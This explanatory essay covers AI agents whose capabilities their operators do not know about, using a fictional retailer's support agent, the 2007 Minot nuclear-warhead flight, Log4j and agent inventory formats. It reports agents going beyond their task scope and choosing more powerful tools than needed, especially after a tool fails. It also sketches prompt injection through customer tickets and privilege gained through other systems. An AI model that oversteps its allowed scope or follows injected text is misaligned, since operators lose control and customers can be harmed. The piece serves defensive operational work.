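# Dangerous capabilities that operators of AI systems do not know are active

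## What a deployed AI system can do, and what its operator knows

A capability of an AI system is something it can do, such as summarise a document, send an email or delete a database. A deployed system's capabilities depend on its AI model, the software around the model, the accounts the system can use and the networks it sits on. Different people usually look after each of these, so the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and answers for what it does, can lose track of what it can do. The same problem has occurred with older technology. In 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew with six nuclear warheads that nobody knew were aboard.

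A milder form of this problem looks common among companies that use AI. In a survey by the research firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents go beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That figure measures behaviour, not hidden capabilities, but an agent can exceed its scope only if it has been left able to do so. Many operators would also struggle to reconstruct what happened. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

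### A support agent and its parts

Suppose a retailer uses an AI system on its customer-support desk. In its list of systems, the company describes this one as "reads tickets", where a ticket is the file on one customer's request. The company has added two notes under that description: the system alerts the duty manager to urgent tickets, and it holds any reply to a customer until a person approves it.

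The system is an agent, an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, often over many steps without a human in between. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as one that runs a command, sends mail or queries a database. The support agent's connector to the ticketing system has functions for searching, reading, answering and deleting tickets.

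The model only produces text. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, acts on that text. It sends the model a request together with descriptions of the available tools. If the model's output names a tool and the values to pass to it, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a step limit.

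The agent also needs a credential for the ticketing system, meaning a key, token or password that makes another system accept its requests. The whole setup runs in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems. The retailer configured this one to allow traffic only to the ticketing system and the paging service.

### When an action is available

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, models an agent as four things: a language model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the privileges the agent holds. Applied to a single action, that description yields a test. The action is available only when four conditions hold together:

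- the model is able to do it, which includes working out the steps;
- a tool path exists that turns the model's text into the action;
- the target system accepts a credential for it;
- the request can reach the target.

An action is possible only when all four conditions are met, and three can be in place for months while the fourth is missing. Whoever supplies the fourth creates the capability, often without knowing about the other three, so a capability can appear that nobody chose. At the retailer, a software supplier upgrades the model, a developer installs connectors, an administrator hands out credentials and a network engineer decides what the sandbox can reach. Each may make a small, sensible change and have no reason to ask whether it makes a new action possible.

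*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists ways an agent can change after someone has authorised it, including updates to its model, prompt, tools, configuration, memory, learned skills and harness. A security control can also fail while the agent stays the same. A model update is the easiest change to overlook, because a new version arrives without anyone changing the permissions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that harnesses for its Claude models rest on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as the model improves. If an operator left a command-line tool in place because last year's model could do little with it, the upgraded model may be able to do more with the same tool.

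An agent may also reach a target through a system that someone else runs. Goel describes an agent in a sandbox that can start a company's automated software-release process. That process runs with production credentials, so the agent can use it to make changes that its own credentials would not allow. The support desk could have the same problem. Suppose its agent can tag tickets, and a rule in the billing system pays store credit on every ticket tagged "compensate". The agent can then pay out store credit without a payment tool or payment credential.

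Even a complete list of individual tool calls will understate what an agent can do, because some dangers come from combinations. Agents commonly have access to private data, read untrusted text and can send messages out. When an agent has all three, a stranger's text can steer it into sending the private data away. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) attributes this danger to what the agent holds at once, not to any single call.

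### Effective, recorded and hidden capability

Effective capability, *E*, is the set of actions a system can take, given its model, tools, credentials and connections. Recorded capability, *R*, is the set of actions the operator has documented that it can take. Hidden capability, *E* − *R*, is the set of actions the system can take but the operator has not documented, whether or not anyone concealed them. *R* − *E* is the set of documented actions that the system cannot take, which may include abilities or safeguards that people rely on.

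Parkinson and colleagues define effective authority, which is close to *E*, as every operation on every resource that an agent can cause its deployment to perform at a given time, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. They count every permission in force, which amounts to assuming that the model can use all of them. That seems the right default for an operator who has not tested the model.

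Back at the support desk, the ticketing system is Zendesk, a commercial product, and the agent's credential is an old-style token that an administrator created before the agent existed. As Zendesk's *Migrating from API tokens to OAuth access tokens* explains, such a token has no limits of its own: it opens whatever the user behind it may use. The agent therefore has an administrator's reach into the ticketing system. The credential for the paging service, meanwhile, expired in the spring. Six actions give this result:

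| Action | In the record? | Model able? | Tool path? | Credential accepted? | Target reachable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Known |
| Delete a ticket | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Reply to a customer without approval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hidden |
| Hold a reply until a person approves | Yes | Yes | No, only a written instruction | Not needed | Not needed | On paper |
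| Alert the duty manager | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, expired | Yes | On paper |
| Issue a refund | No | Yes | No | No | No | Neither |

So *E* contains reading, deleting and replying without approval, while *R* contains reading, holding replies and alerting the manager. The sets share only reading, but each has three members, so an auditor who only counted the entries would find nothing wrong.

The two rows about replies are related. The retailer wrote "ask a person before you answer a customer" into the agent's instructions and then recorded the approval step as a safeguard. Pirch and colleagues found that such instructions guide a model's output but do not enforce anything, and that later text can override them. On a support desk, strangers supply that later text. A customer can write a ticket that reads like an order to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection, and no software checks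 the model's response before it reaches the send function. Whenever a safeguard is recorded but not enforced, the action it was supposed to stop is in *E* − *R*.

The dead alert does harm in another way. Staff who believe that urgent tickets reach the duty manager will stop looking for urgent tickets.

Zendesk will permanently switch off the old tokens on 30 April 2027, which gives the retailer a chance to repair part of this. The replacement tokens have scopes, which limit what a token may do. If the agent's token has only the "tickets:read" scope, which covers reading tickets, then deleting and replying both fail the credential condition and are no longer in *E*. But a developer who leaves the scope out of the request gets a token that can both read and write. The agent would still read tickets as usual, so its daily work would not reveal the mistake.

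### Absent, locked, dormant, active

An operator who has found a capability still has to ask what state it is in.

A capability is absent if a necessary piece is missing. The support agent, for example, cannot issue refunds until somebody adds a tool, a credential and a connection. This is the safest state because it does not depend on how the agent behaves. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for withholding credentials because nobody can misuse a credential that was never issued, however good the agent becomes at reasoning or evasion.

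A locked capability has all its parts in place, but something outside the agent blocks it until someone other than the agent releases it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a simple version in the company's products. Users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. A locked action is outside *E* until someone releases it, but it still belongs in the operator's notes because the lock may fail. A line in the agent's instructions does not count as a lock, for the reason the retailer's approval step showed.

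Dormant capabilities are available and unlocked, but nothing in the system's present work triggers them. Software engineers are familiar with the problem. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* covers unused functions and branches that a program cannot reach under its current configuration, and recommends removing them where possible because they raise the chance of an unexpected result. Strictly, an unreachable branch has no tool path today, but one edit to a settings file can give it one, so it is prudent to list it as dormant anyway. Whole agents can also go dormant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reported that agents nobody uses any more keep their credentials and access.

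A capability is active when the system's ordinary work uses it or can set it off at any time.

A conventional program runs the steps its programmers wrote, so the difference between its dormant and active functions is fairly clear. The difference is less clear in an agent, because the model picks the tool at each step and may pick one that nobody expected it to need. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that called only for reading and writing files. In four of ten runs without safeguards, it went beyond the task, typically by using its command-line tool. Ten runs are too few to establish a reliable rate, but *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and also found that most of them sometimes chose a more powerful tool than the job required. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. Models made such choices markedly more often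 after a tool had failed. These are not the newest models, and the rates have probably changed. Still, the support agent's delete function may stay dormant only until a less drastic way of clearing a duplicate ticket returns an error.

The worst case is a capability that is active without the operator's knowledge. An operator who knows that an agent can delete tickets will log deletions, keep backups and decide in advance whom to call. Without these precautions, the first sign of trouble is the damage, and staff then look for the cause in the wrong place. If tickets vanish from the retailer's desk, nobody has a reason to suspect a system recorded as one that "reads tickets". The logs may not help much either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, notes that an agent's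 tools may operate outside the area its operator monitors. In one of its scenarios, an attacker works through a trusted purchasing agent, and the audit trail looks legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's identity.

An unknown capability that is locked or dormant is bad too, but it leaves some time to find it.

### Least privilege

Operators can narrow the gap between *E* and *R* from either side, by learning more or by allowing less. The second approach has a name, least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975. In the wording that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reproduces, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from accident or error. Malice was not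 the main worry. (Security writers sometimes use "capability" in a narrower sense that also appears in the 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use some object. That is nearer to a credential.)

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has selected, what values it may pass to the tool, how much data the tool may return, and what the agent may hand on to a sub-agent. The retailer could limit the agent's visible tools to a single "read ticket" function and still let it read every ticket the company has ever received.

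Practice falls far short of the rule. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Convenience explains much of this. A token that can only read one code repository is enough for an agent to summarise that repository's open issues, but the same agent may need to fix a failing build an hour later, so people issue a broad token at the start.

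Least privilege is useful to an operator who does not fully know a system because it can remove powers that nobody has discovered. This works only if the operator starts with no permissions and adds those the task needs. If the operator instead starts with existing permissions and removes those that look excessive, any excess that nobody noticed will remain.

### How the gap opens

A record that was right on the day someone wrote it can come apart from the system in several ways, and the list is much the same for an aircraft as for an AI agent:

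- Someone mistakes one object, account or system for another, and the dangerous one goes where the harmless one should have gone.
- Old functions stay in place after their work has ended, and a later change sets them running.
- A credential carries more authority than its label suggests, as with the permission named "webhooks:write" in Zendesk's *Announcing more granular OAuth client scopes*, which also covers deleting.
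- A supplier or another team changes a part of the system, and the operator does not hear of it.
- A connection stays open that the operator believes closed, like the path to the internet in some evaluations of Anthropic's Claude models.
- The model has an ability that nobody tested for.

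## The 2007 flight of six nuclear warheads nobody knew were aboard

Mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one is the simplest way for a capability to go unnoticed. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota made that mistake with six nuclear warheads and loaded them onto a B-52 bomber. The next day, the bomber flew them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, more than 1,400 miles away. For about 36 hours, nobody in the Air Force noticed that the warheads were missing.

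The Air Force was moving its AGM-129 cruise missiles to Barksdale before retiring them. An AGM-129 can carry either a W80-1 nuclear warhead or an inert payload, and the two look the same from a few steps away. A B-52 carries twelve of the missiles, six on a rack called a pylon under each wing. Before each flight, technicians at Minot were supposed to replace all twelve warheads with inert payloads. This time they had done so on only one of the two pylons that flew.

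### How the wrong pylon got onto the list

*Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, by the Air Force's investigator, Major General Douglas Raaberg, traced the error to the squadron that maintained Minot's missiles. Managers there signed a printed weekly schedule and then ignored it. People worked instead from slides that a junior airman prepared for meetings, and from their own notes.

In mid-August the plan was to send pylons GZ203 and GZ377. After managers had signed that week's schedule, maintenance supervisors replaced GZ203 with GZ358, whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. Schedulers entered the change in a detailed job list but did not update the slides. Technicians then removed the warheads from GZ358 and GZ377, as the job list required.

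On 22 August the squadron planned the following week, and its slides still listed GZ203 for the flight. Supervisors hurried through the next day's meeting because a power cut was due in the building. One of them wrote down GZ203 and GZ377 and later copied both numbers onto a whiteboard. The bomb wing's formal schedule also listed GZ203, the wrong pylon, so the crew that fetched it was following an approved order.

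Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017) puts the change on the slides but not on the official schedule, the reverse of Raaberg's chronology. Raaberg's chronology, which gives dates, is the better guide here, and it fits the account in the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The board advises the Pentagon, and the retired general Larry Welch led its inquiry.

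### From the bunker to Louisiana

A bad list should not have been enough to put warheads on an aircraft, because the rules required four groups to check the payload in turn: the crew that opened the bunker, the crew that towed the pylon, the crew chief who accepted it at the aircraft, and the aircrew. The check was easy, since each missile has a small diamond-shaped window through which anyone with a flashlight can read the label on the payload.

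The bunker crew had to check every missile inside before doing anything else. The Defense Science Board estimated that this should take about 45 minutes, but GZ203 left the bunker in little more than 20. Crews had got into the habit of hooking up the trailer during the checks. One sergeant told Raaberg that he had asked a colleague whether GZ203 was "good to go" and was told it was. The sergeant named an airman as one of the inspectors, but the airman was new to the job and denied that anyone had given him the task.

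Minot also marked its disarmed pylons with two sheets of printer paper reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE", one on each side. The sheets were on GZ377 but not on GZ203. Surveillance cameras photographed both pylons on their way out, but nobody on the crew remarked on the difference.

One person, the chief of the maintenance bay, objected. While the crew was at the bunkers, she told a supervisor in the handling section by phone that GZ203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to get back to her and opened a schedule on the shared drive, which did not list GZ203. He then called the crew, who told him that he had the wrong schedule and that the pylon was on the whiteboard. He found GZ203 on the whiteboard and on another schedule, and let the move go ahead without calling her back. He trusted these records over her first-hand knowledge, but both repeated the original mistake.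 Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the operation if the supervisor had called her back.

The control room that authorised the move could also have caught the error, because its tracking software correctly listed pylon GZ203 as carrying nuclear warheads. The controller gave permission without checking the software, and testified that nobody had trained him to check it. The Air Force's correct record did not prevent the error because everyone who handled the pylon was using a different one.

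The tow drivers were supposed to check the payloads before connecting their trailers. The driver who took GZ377 admitted that he had skipped this step because he was sure his load was disarmed, which it was. Raaberg found no credible evidence that the other driver had confirmed anything about GZ203.

Sources differ on whether the crew chief at the aircraft had to check the payload. The Defense Science Board lists a payload check at this point and found that the same checklist applied whatever the missiles contained. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment*, write that Minot's crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons and no instruction to check on a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. Both accounts may be accurate, the first about the written rules and the second about how people at Minot understood them. The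 loading crew did its job properly and confirmed that every missile displayed a white "S" for safe, but a missile with a warhead in safe condition displays the same letter. The bomber then stood overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require.

On the morning of 30 August, the aircrew's radar navigator was required to check all twelve missiles but checked only one, which was on the right-hand pylon, GZ377, and was inert. The navigator said that the training had covered only spot checks. Most of the witnesses Raaberg asked thought that even a spot check should include both pylons. Checking one missile on each pylon would have exposed the error, because all six missiles on a pylon had the same kind of payload.

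The B-52 took off at 8:40 a.m. and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, where it stood for nine hours without a special guard. At about 8:30 p.m., a crew arrived to unload the missiles, which they also believed were disarmed. One airman saw something wrong on the left pylon and called a supervisor, who shone a flashlight through the missile's window and found a live warhead. The five airmen there guarded the aircraft until security forces came.

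The aircrew could not have armed or launched the missiles, because doing so required codes kept elsewhere. But in an emergency they could have dropped the missiles to save weight without knowing they carried nuclear warheads. At a February 2008 hearing, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell said that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. When the chairman, Carl Levin, asked whether the pilots had known about the weapons, Darnell said they had not and agreed that this made a difference. He later said the chance that an aircraft accident would break open a warhead and release plutonium was very small but not zero.

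### How the safeguards had worn away

Several of the safeguards at Minot had once been stronger. The Air Force forbade storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together until at least 1992, and Spencer and colleagues found no record of when that rule ended. By 2007 space was short and the two kinds shared bunkers. Disarmed pylons had once had placards on several sides and orange cones around them. No written order described these markings, which allowed them to be reduced to sheets of paper.

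The Air Force had also stopped formally transferring custody of bomber weapons, which left storage only for exercises. In a formal transfer, the people involved checked serial numbers and signed for the weapons at each handover. The practice continued for warheads on intercontinental missiles, which regularly travel off base.

Darnell blamed a breakdown in leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen. The Defense Science Board thought the problem had been building for more than a decade, and it had better evidence. When it talked to other crews, it found widespread confusion about the rules, and some did not think that an instruction to "verify which payload is installed" required them to look at the payload.

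### The nose cones sent to Taiwan

In March 2008 the United States recovered four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman III nuclear missiles from Taiwan, which had received them instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The parts contained no warheads, but they were classified.

Spencer and colleagues trace the error to 2005, when a missile base in Wyoming sent the four assemblies to a military warehouse in Utah. Staff in Wyoming put the paperwork inside the container and left the stock number off the outside. In Utah nobody opened the container or returned the signed receipt, and nobody in Wyoming asked why the receipt had not come. Later the barcode failed to scan. Without looking inside, warehouse staff picked a stock number that matched the container's hazard class, which was the number for a helicopter battery. They labelled the container accordingly and put it on a shelf.

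After that, the label and the stock record matched, so anyone who compared them would have found nothing wrong. *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), a report by former defense secretary James Schlesinger's Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, dates the two shipments to October and November 2006. Taiwan reported the mistake in January 2007, but had to ask repeatedly before the US government acknowledged it fourteen months later. The Air Force has since taken back distribution of such parts from the agency that ran the warehouse, and introduced a system to track the location and condition of each one.

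### Dismissals, reorganisation and inspections

The Air Force soon removed the commander of Minot's munitions squadron. In October 2007 it also relieved three colonels, the heads of the bomb wing and its maintenance group at Minot and the head of the operations group at Barksdale. The two at Minot had taken command only that June, according to *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Raaberg told the Senate that about 25 people had failed in some duty. In June 2008, after the Taiwan shipment also came to light, Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked for the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, T. Michael Moseley.

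Schlesinger's group concluded that no senior leader in the Air Force "owned" the nuclear mission. It recommended putting bombers and land-based missiles under one command, which began work in August 2009 as Air Force Global Strike Command. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised the group for drifting from fixing problems into promoting nuclear weapons. That criticism is fair for much of the report, but the finding about ownership does not depend on views about deterrence. Welch's inquiry had also found confusion over who could authorise moving a nuclear weapon out of storage.

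Earlier inspections had given little warning. Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996, with one failure in 2003. Units could know the date of an inspection as much as 18 months ahead, and a later Air Force review found that many picked their best people for it. But in June 2007 a two-person crew at Minot failed an unannounced test on opening bunkers and checking missiles. A sergeant from that crew was on the team that fetched GZ203 two months later.

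The wing regained its nuclear certification in March 2008. That May, according to news reports cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, it received unsatisfactory grades for security failures during mock attacks. The Defense Science Board examined the subject again about three and a half years after the flight. It found progress but also serious remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. WSVN's *Air Force relieves 6 officers at nuclear base after lapses* describes another round of dismissals at Minot years later.

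### Handing over an agent

The Defense Science Board recommended separate storage for nuclear weapons, and serial-number checks and signatures whenever a nuclear-capable missile changes hands. Its advice and the failures at Minot and in Utah suggest some rules for handing over anything dangerous. Suppose the developers of the retailer's support agent are about to hand it to the team that will run it.

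The receiving team should inspect the agent before reading the handover document. It can get the list of tools from the running harness, look up in the ticketing system what the agent's credential permits, and have the agent try a forbidden action on a dummy record. If the agent can delete a dummy ticket, it can probably delete a real one, however the developers have described it. When there is no time to test everything, the team should test at least one action under each credential, just as the navigator should have looked at both pylons. If somebody doubts the result, the team should inspect the agent again rather than consult a second document, which may repeat the same error.

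Dangerous and harmless versions should also look different. Minot rightly put its signs on the harmless pylons, because if someone forgets a sign, the only result is an extra check on a harmless pylon. But this works only when people treat an unmarked pylon as live, and Minot's crew did not. A software release process can enforce this rule by refusing any agent without a "read-only" mark and sending it for a full review. The process should generate that mark from the permissions actually in force, because a label that someone types in can be wrong, as the battery number in Utah was.

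Developers often give an agent broad powers while they build it, such as permission to delete the test tickets they create. If that version is stored with the read-only one, a single wrong version number can release it to customers. Storing the two separately makes this mistake less likely. Giving the development version credentials that the live system rejects makes the mistake much less harmful, because the agent can't use its extra powers there, much like a missile carrying an inert payload.

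Finally, the receiving team should sign for the agent. The closest thing an agent has to a serial number is a list of the exact versions of its model, harness, instructions and tools, with an identifier for each credential. The team should compare that list with what is running before signing it. Until the team signs, the developers remain responsible for the agent, and if no signature arrives they have to find out why. Anyone involved should also be able to pause the handover until their objection is resolved to their satisfaction. At Minot, the chief of the maintenance bay was right about GZ203, but the move went ahead because a colleague did not call her back.

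### Where the comparison is weak

A warhead is much easier to keep track of than an agent's powers. It is a single object with a serial number, and after the flight the Air Force was able to check every nuclear weapon in its custody. An agent's powers are spread across several systems and can't all be seen in one place, so an inspector can examine every system and still miss a power.

A bigger difference is that an agent may be able to do more after a model upgrade than when the team accepted it, while an inert missile does not acquire a warhead while it sits in a bunker. An upgrade involves no handover, so nobody has an occasion to check the agent again. The signature therefore covers the agent only as it was on the day of signing, and the operator needs to treat a later change to any of its parts as a new handover.

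A mistake with an AI agent can also do more harm straight away. The B-52's crew could not have used the warheads on board, but an agent that starts with a working credential can use it within a minute.

Checks on software are easier to automate than checks on missiles. Checking twelve missiles takes a person with a flashlight, and people skip dull tasks. A script can compare an AI agent's permissions with the signed list every hour, but it will only check the systems that somebody thought to include.

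## Listing what an AI agent can do

Before a team can take responsibility for an agent, someone has to write down what the agent can do. A capability inventory is a maintained list of what each deployed system can do, how it does it, and who is responsible for it. Organisations that list their software usually list the programs and libraries inside it. Such a list can be complete and still omit something dangerous that one of those components does, as a flaw in the free program Log4j showed in December 2021.

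### Log4j and lists of components

Developers had built Log4j, which records what other software does, such as each failed login, into thousands of software packages. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, traces the flaw in Log4j to July 2013, when a volunteer proposed a function that let it look up data on other servers. The project's team accepted the function, which also acted on text inside the messages that Log4j recorded. As a result, thousands of products had a hidden capability for eight years. If a stranger typed a certain kind of address into a login form and the software logged it, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it.

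An engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the official fix, and owners then had to find every copy they ran. The foundation behind Log4j had no list of its users, and common scanning methods often missed copies inside other products. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its whole response, including searches and repairs, which is roughly what sixteen people work in a year. The damage was lighter than many experts had predicted, and the board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

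A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In theory, an owner with an SBOM for every product could have searched them all for "Log4j" within minutes. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that used SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy that way. Suppliers described components differently and left out version numbers, which made the lists hard for software to read.

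Better tools can fix those faults, but even a perfect SBOM would have shown an owner only where Log4j was, not that it could run a stranger's code. The board thought a security expert could have spotted the danger in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for such a review.

Once owners knew about the function, they could stop it without waiting for an upgrade. Some deleted the file that contained it. Others blocked outgoing traffic so that Log4j could not reach an attacker's server. Both repairs were quick compared with the search, but an owner who knew only the component's name could not have made them.

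### AgentRiskBOM

A component list is even less useful for an agent. Two copies of the retailer's support agent could have identical SBOMs even if one holds a read-only token and the other holds an administrator's token.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, call this problem "capability opacity". They mean that nobody has a structured account of what a deployed agent can access, remember, change and delegate, or of what its operator could prove afterwards. Their remedy is a file with a fixed format that sits alongside an SBOM and refers to it for the components. Its main fields cover:

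- **Tools:** where each tool comes from, what it may do, its side effects and a risk tier.
- **Credentials:** how broad each one is, where the operator stores it and how often it changes.
- **Autonomy:** how much the agent does without a person, and the riskiest tier of tool it can use.
- **Approval gates:** which actions wait for a person, and whether an emergency stop exists.
- **Memory:** what the agent keeps, for how long, how sensitive it is and which documents the agent can retrieve.
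- **Communication between agents:** which agents it may hand work to, what memory they share and whose identity the next agent uses.
- **Logs:** whether the operator keeps records of prompts, tool calls, retrievals, approvals and changes to memory, and whether anyone could alter them.

Other fields record the owner, the model, the harness and a hash of the instructions. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, so a reviewer can detect an edit without reading the instructions. Any field can also hold "unknown", which is useful because readers tend to take a blank under "other agents" to mean that there are none.

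Because the file is structured data, a program can compare two versions field by field. If release 15 of an agent has a delete tool that release 14 lacked, the program reports the added tool, and the release process can stop until someone reviews it. Dutta and Moharir tested this on files describing 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and OpenHands. They made 33 changes to the files, such as adding tools, widening permissions, removing approval gates and switching off logs. The program found all 33 and labelled each correctly.

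This is less impressive than it sounds, because the changes were edits to the files, and a program that compares two structured files should find every edit. In a real company, a developer may add a tool without updating the file, and the program would then find no difference. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their method depends on accurate declarations.

Dutta and Moharir also compared AgentRiskBOM with existing formats. On a list of 16 kinds of information, AgentRiskBOM scored 14 and an ordinary SBOM scored 1. The SBOM was bound to do badly, because Dutta and Moharir chose the list themselves and most of it applies only to agents. The comparison is a fair summary of what SBOMs leave out, but it does not show that reviewers who use AgentRiskBOM catch more dangers, because no reviewers took part. A better test would be to plant dangerous permissions in some agents and ask security staff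 to find them with and without the AgentRiskBOM file.

According to the files, seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools. On a 100-point scale for whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident, coding agents averaged 34.6 and agents that answer questions from stored documents averaged 21.0.

AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent an overall risk score, which operators should treat with caution. When Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, the rankings were similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "moderate" or "high", only 46% of the time. The score may help a security team decide which agent to look at first, but it is a poor substitute for a description of what the agent could do.

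### Grading the evidence

Some entries in an inventory have been tested, while others only repeat what a developer said. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) scores a claim and its evidence separately. It gives one released version of an agent zero to seven stripes, based on 40 "capabilities", its term for good engineering features such as "a run cannot continue without limit". Each feature gets a rating from 0 to 3, and its evidence gets a grade, with documentation the lowest and independent testing the highest. An agent can earn two stripes on its code and documents alone, but to earn more it must demonstrate its safety features in actual runs.

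Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public agents, using language models to judge them from code and documents alone. Seventeen agents earned one stripe and one earned two. For the other twelve, the judges had not seen the files they needed and could not settle on a level. When the judges reviewed the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, compared with only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed.

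The stripes don't mean much yet, because Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and have not validated the levels. But the last figure should worry anyone who reviews agents, because it suggests that a verdict can depend heavily on which files the reviewer happened to see.

An inventory should therefore record how the operator knows each entry is true. Three grades are probably enough for a company. An entry is "stated" if it comes from a document or somebody's word, "read" if the team saw it in the live settings, and "tried" if the team attempted the action on dummy data. The retailer's approval step was only "stated", and one attempt to send a reply to a dummy customer would have revealed the problem.

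### Finding the agents

An operator has to find its agents before it can describe them. It knows about the agents it built, but it may not know about those added when an employee connects an assistant to a work mailbox, or when a supplier switches on an agent inside a product the company already uses. An opinion piece in IT Brief Australia says Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow can contain agents, and compares the spread of agents with the earlier sprawl of cloud software.

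Asking staff is a reasonable start, but a better search begins with the systems the company most wants to protect, because an agent can act on a system only if the system accepts its credentials. The retailer can ask its Zendesk administrator for a list of every token and connected application, then find out who uses each one. A token that nobody can explain may belong to a forgotten agent. The retailer should repeat this for its mail, code, cloud and billing systems.

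Other searches fill some of the gaps. Expense claims show who pays for AI services, network records show which machines contact model suppliers, and the settings pages of large business products show which agents a supplier has enabled. The hardest agent to find is one that works through an employee's login, because the logs record its actions as the employee's. Some agents also start sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes. Listing each one would be impractical, so the parent agent's entry should note that it can create them and what access it can pass on.

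The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that operators keep a trusted registry of agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. They also recommend denying access to any agent or key missing from the registry. On systems that enforce this rule, an unregistered agent fails the credential condition and can do nothing.

Surveys don't reliably show how many organisations could produce a full list. Some organisations in Zorz's report said they could audit every agent action, which would require knowing about all their agents, but a respondent who had overlooked one would have given the same answer. Counting unexplained tokens across a sample of companies would provide much better evidence.

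### Tools, credentials, an owner and the worst action

Once the team has found an agent, it should list the agent's tools, again from the running harness rather than the design document. A connector can add functions nobody asked for, as the retailer's connector added deletion. The team should note each tool's supplier and version, because an update may expand what the tool can do.

For each credential, the entry should give the user account behind it, its expiry date and anything else that uses it. Working out exactly what a credential permits can take much longer. Until somebody has done that, whoever writes the entry should assume that the agent can do everything the account can.

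One named person should then be responsible for the agent, rather than a department, where everyone can assume that a colleague is watching it. That person needs the authority to switch the agent off and a deputy to cover holidays. If that person leaves and nobody takes over, the company should suspend the agent's credentials. Otherwise it may become another forgotten agent that still has access to company data.

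Finally, the entry needs a plain sentence about the worst action the agent could take. To find it, the team can go through the credentials and ask what harm the agent could do with each, in one call or in a thousand, and whether anyone could undo that harm. The agencies advise operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it is better to ignore likelihood here, because people tend to leave out what they think will never happen.

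The worst action may also require tools that the agent itself does not have. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent much like the retailer's sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. Its operator has added another company's scheduling component without checking what access the component needs. An attacker takes over the component and, through the agent, uses functions that manage customers' accounts. From there the attacker reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An inventory of only the support agent's tools would not include refunds, so an entry should also list what the agent is connected to.

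### A sample entry

After a day or two of searching, the retailer's entry for its support agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support desk agent, release 14, in live use | Read |
| Accountable person | Helen Marsh, head of customer support; deputy Tom Reid | Stated; both have agreed |
| Purpose | Reads tickets and drafts replies | Stated |
| Model | The supplier's current version; upgrades arrive automatically | Read |
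| Instructions | Version 9, hash on file; two developers can edit them | Read |
| Tools | Search, read, answer and delete tickets; page the duty manager | Read from the running harness |
| Ticketing credential | Old-style Zendesk token with an administrator's powers; stops working on 30 April 2027 | Read |
| Paging credential | Expired, so urgent alerts do not arrive | Tried |
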